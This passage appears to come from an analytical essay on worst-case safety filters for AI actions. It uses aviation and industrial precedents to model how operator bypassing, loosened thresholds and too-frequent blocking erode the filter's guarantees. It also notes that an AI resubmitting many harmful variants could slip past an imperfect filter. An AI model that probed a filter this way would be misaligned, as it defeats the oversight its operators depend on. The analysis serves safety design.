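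In one example, an advisory creates a danger. An aircraft climbing at 1,980 feet per minute is 20 seconds from passing another that is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If nothing changes, the first aircraft will be about 560 feet above the second when they pass. The table's advisory for the first aircraft is not to climb. If its pilot levels off at 0.25 g, the gap will be only about 30 feet, unless ACAS X changes the advisory in time.

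Jeannin and colleagues, who checked only the first advisory, accept that some departures from the safe regions may be deliberate, because ACAS X sometimes delays or softens an advisory to avoid a needless alert. A rule that allowed only provably safe first advisories would have prevented the dangerous level-off, but it would probably also have caused more disruptive alerts in encounters that would have resolved themselves. The researchers instead passed the questionable cases to the developers, who had already found some of the same problems in simulation and planned to fix them.

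A later proof, in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), allows the other aircraft to maneuver independently, including in confused ways that interfere with safety. This is more realistic, but a system that had to alert whenever safety was unproved could give needless alerts, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the other aircraft may suddenly change its vertical speed by 1,500 feet per minute. In 20 seconds that would move it 500 feet up or down, so only a predicted gap of at least 600 feet would guarantee the 100 feet needed to rule out a near-collision. The system would then have to alert whenever two aircraft legally passed 500 feet apart, which is the kind of needless alert ACAS X was meant to reduce.

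### What happens when the filter is off

The ACAS X proofs assume that pilots follow the advisories, which pilots using TCAS often fail to do. A proof about an AI filter has a similar gap. It covers only actions that pass through the filter, and only while the filter keeps the settings that the verifier assumed. The protection model from the previous section can be adapted to show how much this matters. If a share r of actions go through the filter and the rest carry the AI's unfiltered risk u, the risk per action is at most

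r × e + (1 − r) × u

Suppose that 1 unfiltered action in 10,000 causes harm.

| Limit e | Actions that go through the filter | Harmful actions per million, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 100% | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 2 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 95% | 5.1 |

Bypassing the filter for one action in 100 doubles the maximum risk. A limit ten times stricter nearly offsets this, but only if people do not bypass the filter more often as a result. If the stricter limit raises bypassing from 1 to 5 per cent of actions, the AI becomes more dangerous than it was under the looser limit.

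The table is based on the assumption that people bypass the filter at random, but they are more likely to override it for actions it has blocked, which are riskier than average. In the earlier example, 1 blocked action in 500 is harmful, 20 times the overall rate. An operator who approved all 50 blocked actions each day would remove the filter's whole benefit, even though 95 per cent of actions would still pass through it normally.

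Nobody appears to have published bypass rates for a worst-case AI filter in use, so the size of this effect is unknown. A filter that blocked something fifty times a day would be more like the permission prompts of coding agents, which many programmers skip, than the rare terrain warnings that British airline crews obeyed.

Developers can send most blocked actions back to the AI instead of to a person, as Claude Code's auto mode does, but this gives the AI more chances to find a mistake in the filter. If a filter misses 2 per cent of harmful actions and an AI tries 50 independent harmful variants, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64 per cent. Bengio and colleagues raise a related concern that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the estimate of risk.

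### A filter that nobody can switch off

One reply is to make bypassing impossible. In the designs Dalrymple and colleagues describe, the AI cannot act on the world unless the verifier approves. They also propose hardware that erases its secret keys if somebody tampers with it, and chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time. If these measures succeeded, r would be 1 and the guarantee would hold for every action, no matter how much false alarms annoyed the operators.

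People would still be under pressure to get work done, though, and might weaken the filter while leaving it on. Staff at Taum Sauk did this to the reservoir's automatic shutdown. With an AI filter, somebody could raise e, remove the most alarming models from M or narrow the definition of harm, and the proof would still be valid but would guarantee less safety.

Changing a threshold is easy, and the effect may be hard to see. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a robot filter in which one calibration number sets how cautious it is. The researchers replayed 15 action sequences at a strict setting and a looser one, and the filter kept the robot out of the forbidden region at both. Fifteen runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 18 per cent, so they cannot show that the looser setting is safe enough when the aim is to prevent rare disasters. Even so, a manager who wanted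 fewer interventions could reasonably cite such a result.

Customers can also switch to another product. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that expensive safety measures impose a "safety tax", which gives developers an incentive to drop them. They answer that once researchers have built good specifications and verification tools, applying them to each new AI will be cheap. That may be true, but users would still lose work every time the filter stopped a harmless action. Only a less restrictive filter, or a rule that binds every supplier, would remove that reason to switch.

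The counter-reply weakens the case for a permanent filter but doesn't defeat it. A change to e or M can require approval and leave a record, whereas an operator can approve a blocked action in a second without anyone noticing. Dalrymple and colleagues also want regulators and the public to be able to challenge a developer's assumptions. But a weakened setting may affect every user, while an operator's override usually affects one task. Locking the filter on therefore helps most if outsiders can see its settings and somebody checks each change, as engineers did before relaxing the trip settings of US reactors.

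A filter that nobody can override is also a problem when blocking an action is dangerous. Braking was harmless in the maze, but an AI running a power grid could cause damage by failing to act. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest disabling an AI when events contradict its world model and having a trustworthy backup take over. That check would be another safety system with its own threshold, and its false alarms would be spurious trips.

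### What developers should measure and record

The following requirements are inferences from the other cases. Several have precedents in aviation and industry, but nobody has tested any of them on a worst-case AI filter.

Developers should publish how often their filters block harmless actions. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the frequency of alerts in safe encounters as the main measure of whether a collision avoidance system suits everyday flying. Extending this to AI is an inference. Developers should assume a realistic share of harmful actions when calculating the figure, and also report the number of blocks per operator per day. A blocked action has no outcome to check, so they would have to simulate its effects, as Mootz and colleagues did, or ask experts to judge a sample.

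Each block should come with a reason that the operator can check. In the laboratory, people kept responding to unreliable alarms when checking was easy, which suggests that operators would also keep heeding an AI filter if its blocks were easy to check. A worst-case filter could report which model in M predicted the most harm and what outcome it predicted. If the operator found evidence that ruled this model out, the developer could remove it from M and unblock the action without raising e. This works only if people can understand the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues also want it to be understandable for other reasons.

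Developers should log every override and every change to e, M or the specification. The standard for industrial safety systems already requires plants to log bypasses. In aviation, according to Katz and colleagues, regulators and researchers collect the reports that TCAS and ACAS X broadcast with each resolution advisory, and the findings helped the developers of ACAS X reduce unwanted alerts dramatically. This suggests that AI developers should use their logs to repair the filter as well as to catch people who evade it. If operators stop reporting overrides because they are punished for them, the developer loses the best evidence of where the filter is too cautious.

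The safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, should include how operators respond. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. But if the model includes an operator who always bypasses the filter, the worst case is the unfiltered AI and the guarantee is worthless. If the model leaves that operator out, the proof assumes that nobody will do what the crew did in Nepal. Estimating r from trials and logs would avoid both extremes. The developer could use the estimate to calculate the risk with bypassing included, and commit in advance to reviewing the filter if r falls below the level assumed in the safety case.
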